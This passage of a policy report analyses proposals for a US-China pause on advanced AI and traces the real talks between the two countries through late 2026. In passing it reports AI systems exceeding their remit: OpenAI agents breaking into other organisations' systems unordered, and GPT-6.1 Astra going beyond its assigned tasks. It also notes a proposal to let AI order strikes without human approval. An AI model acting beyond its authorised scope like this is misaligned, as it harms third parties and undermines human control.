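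Gan's assumed monitoring cost is arguably much too high for Plan A. His inspectors take an average of 31 months to find a cheat at the start of the pause, whereas Plan A relies on equipment that continuously monitors every declared data centre. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what he assumes to make a five-week window work, and about a fourteenth for a two-week window. Nobody can say whether it would, because Gan's costs are in invented units and the equipment doesn't exist yet.

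Plan A also threatens a country that cheats with the destruction of its data centres, not only a renewed race. If that loss left the country with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the pause in Gan's main example would hold until about month 31. This works only if the other country really would destroy the data centres.

### Whether a country would punish a cheat

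Davidson thinks it probably wouldn't. If the United States cheated and China found out, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. Fear of retaliation, which discourages the first attack in a nuclear standoff, would here discourage the punishment that the agreement depends on.

China would have an extra reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what they had before the deal. Destroying the rest would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, because otherwise the cheating country could quickly rebuild.

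Speed is another difficulty. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a few days of argument in Beijing could be too long, and the cheat might copy its new model elsewhere before losing its data centres. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would prevent delay, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's computing power, and nobody could stop it. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critic points out that radar can show when missiles are in the air, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might consist of a disagreement among experts.

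Slowing America could benefit China if the deal collapsed and nobody carried out the threat. China would enter the new race with many more chips and all the published American methods. Kokotajlo answers that China's progress mostly follows America's, so slowing America also slows China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His argument fits Gan's model in the short run but is weaker for the 2030s, when Plan A itself would have made China less dependent on American research.

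Davidson still likes the basic idea of the plan. How much his objection matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the chips built under Plan A could create the danger they were meant to reduce.

### Better methods during the pause

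Several critics commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement worry more about research than about chips. One argues that publishing everything would help somebody find a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and wants governments to restrict what researchers share. The project replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A is also meant to slow research by removing the commercial advantage of discoveries, since rivals could read about them, and by letting regulators ban dangerous methods. One author has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from the bans.

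People would still know the banned methods, so a cheat could adopt all of them at once. If methods improved 1.5- to 3-fold a year, the range suggested earlier for research after a stop, five years of unused improvements would multiply a cheat's effective compute by between 8 and 240.

Another critic thinks regulators could at most halve the speed of research. A company might leave the important details out of a paper, and its competitors would copy the method before officials agreed it was dangerous. He would dismantle the chip factories instead, since rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be much more powerful if few other chips existed.

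Davidson proposes a middle option: stop adding chips and let methods improve slowly. His best argument is that governments could easily decide later to build more chips but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. Because a large build-up leaves little time to respond, his proposal seems the safer way to begin, even though better methods could leak to hidden projects.

### Whether governments would want it

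The scenario has no set procedure for settling disputes. When a Chinese company makes a risky discovery in 2031, the American president calls Xi Jinping and they threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks neither country would leave its economy vulnerable to the other on those terms. The authors reply that even this would improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better system. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. But those two countries had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them, which is a much stronger reason to cooperate than a disputed forecast.

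China might also see no need for a deal. Plan A predicts that China would accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it, but the same critic notes that China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, robots and electricity. The project concedes that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to, since the losing side has the most to gain from a tie. This is fair, but both countries have to want the agreement at the same time.

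Citizens might object to the monitoring. The critic fears that governments could read almost everything people ask AI systems, because the plan bans new advanced open-weight models and guarantees private use on only a small share of chips. The project says Plan A would still work if it dropped that ban and allowed far more private use.

Timing may be the hardest obstacle. The authors expect support for a deal to grow as AI becomes more disruptive, and in their scenario governments reach one in 2029. But Kokotajlo's own median forecast is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before that deal.

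## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Plan A describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a full agreement in 2029. In reality, by early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to slow down, limit training or open its data centres to inspectors.

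### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a summit in England in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and promised to study the risks together and cooperate on policy. The declaration is not binding and does not limit what anyone may build. At the same summit, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies on testing new models before release.

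American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. They held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

Biden and Xi Jinping went a little further in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept, since neither country had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine. The presidents did not say how either side would check that the other was complying. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

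The Lima statement also covers only how the two countries use AI, so either government could comply fully while training models as fast as its chips allowed.

### The talks in Beijing and Washington

President Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to start a dialogue on it between their governments, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Keeping such models from criminals and terrorists would make both governments safer without requiring either to give up its own.

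American and Chinese trade officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held the first session of their AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results.

The table compares the U.S. and Chinese versions. The U.S. terms come from the White House's fact sheet, as described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese terms come from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and from the foreign ministry's statement, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

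| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
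| Limits on development | None | None |

The American and Chinese versions differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Chinese officials went on using "artificial intelligence". Trump told reporters he prefers his term because "artificial" means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The difference hardly matters in a plan to hold talks, but in a treaty like MIRI's, a ban on "superintelligence" in the White House's sense would cover every chatbot.

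### What the incident channel could do

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives an example of why the two countries might need one. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without anyone at the company ordering it. If American agents did the same to sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack, but a quick call might prevent retaliation.

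Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. He also asks who would staff each end of the line. Public statements had not answered that by 17 November, or explained what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

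The Chinese side seems to want something more detailed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes what the November session might cover. The two countries would first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a country must report, how soon, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. The article also calls for more countries to have a say. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too short for such details.

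Reporting rules like these would be the first real obligations between the two countries on AI, but they would fall well short of verification. Each government would choose what to report, and could report only what its companies had told it. OpenAI was late to disclose its October restart, so a deadline between governments would do little unless companies had to report to their governments sooner.

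Another weakness is that Bessent and He run the AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but that nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

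Testing is the part of this agenda that could most plausibly lead to delays. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both required the same tests, a model that failed would reach customers later, and neither country's companies would lose ground to the other's by waiting. But sharing test methods does not oblige anyone to use them. Rules on release would also do little to slow research, as was the case when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

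Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They announced no major breakthrough. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day.

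Bessent described the most specific result when he told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major operations by itself. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

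Bessent's version covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that "involved" could mean a commander approving a whole operation or confirming every strike. The two countries could therefore use very different rules for armies that pick targets with AI, and both claim to follow the agreement. Neither country has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

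Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, their first three-way meeting. In a joint declaration, they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The summary in *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, includes nothing about AI.

It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no other outlet seems to have given that date. By 4 December there was no sign of it in the news. China's commerce ministry had announced the September session within a day of the talks ending, so a week without news is some reason to suspect a delay, though the officials could have met privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين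 ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### Each side's reasons for not slowing down

Trump's main reason for not slowing down is that America is ahead. After the September summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at at least a year, perhaps two. He also did not want to share much with China, because he thought a leading country should not open up its work to the one behind it. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he said it needed watching, and rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it.

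His estimate of the lead is about twice what Epoch AI's measurements suggest. If he were right, both Dario Amodei's reasoning and Gan's model imply that the United States could slow down for longer without falling behind. Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, which supports Qian's suspicion that no lead would ever feel large enough.

Bessent gives a different reason, that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. This is a stronger argument against the United States stopping alone than against both countries stopping together, because an agreement that really bound China would also limit those uses.

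Chinese officials talk more about development than about winning. A foreign ministry spokesman called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The most direct Chinese arguments against slowing down come from senior academics, some of whom advise the government. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports how several of them responded at a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new calls for caution on 30 November.

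Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that can go beyond their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports have not stopped innovation. He also said evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accepted that AI has already begun to improve itself, but he would respond by monitoring models continuously.

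Gong has a point about interests, since the two companies asking for a slowdown are among those that would gain most from preserving the present order. But Gao's rule might be stricter than he intends. If regulators held back every model that went beyond its assigned tasks, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, they could delay frontier models quite often.

The American chip controls make a Chinese slowdown even less likely. The rule on chips rented abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Chinese government has good reason to see a proposal to slow down as another attempt to hold China back, since the United States is cutting off its computing power.

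### The United Nations and China's own organisation

The two countries have cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where agreements require little of them. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Neither resolution is binding or mentions a limit on training.

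Their positions have diverged since then. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, which Trump ruled out in his remarks in Shenzhen.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026. In theory the council could go further than any other body, because its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. The summit in Washington ended two days after the briefing and produced no limits of any kind.

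China also has its own 29-member organisation, which Xi launched in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. It could help spread safety standards, but it is an unlikely place to negotiate a halt because it attracts members by promising them more AI.

### Public calls for a pause or a ban

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a pause if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

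No leading laboratory stopped. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. By the estimates given earlier, OpenAI used roughly three and a half times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. The letter probably helped make the dangers of AI a subject for governments, but the Bletchley summit that November produced a promise to study the risks and no agreement to pause.

In October 2025, the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This avoids a problem with the first letter's demand, which would have expired after six months whether or not anything had become safer. The signatories ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. No government has adopted the ban.

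In 2026 people inside the industry also began calling for restraint, in the employees' letter in July and Amodei's essay in September. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Democrats had just won control of both chambers of Congress, but her demand is not party policy, and Trump will be president for two more years.

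### Whether an arms-control treaty is likely

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If so, the talks may be fragile, because a strong new Chinese model could undermine that confidence.

Other analysts doubt that China wants the talks to produce results. Kuo Yu-jen, who studies China at a Taiwanese university, thinks Beijing wanted to use this year's summits to keep talking and put off decisions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the two countries to start with something simpler than AI, such as farm goods, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Yuyuan Tantian, which is part of Chinese state media, reports that people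 in both countries see a better chance of cooperation than they did a few months ago. A state media report published just after a summit is weak evidence of this, but it suggests that Beijing wants people to expect progress.

The Cold War gives some support to both views. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, so a modest channel can come shortly before a real limit. They did not agree to limit the missiles themselves until 1972. The hotline and the test ban also followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened both governments. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, expects military AI to follow a similar pattern, with deadly mistakes continuing until a catastrophic one forces a change. The break-ins of July 2026 got the two countries talking about a hotline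 but evidently did not make either of them consider stopping.
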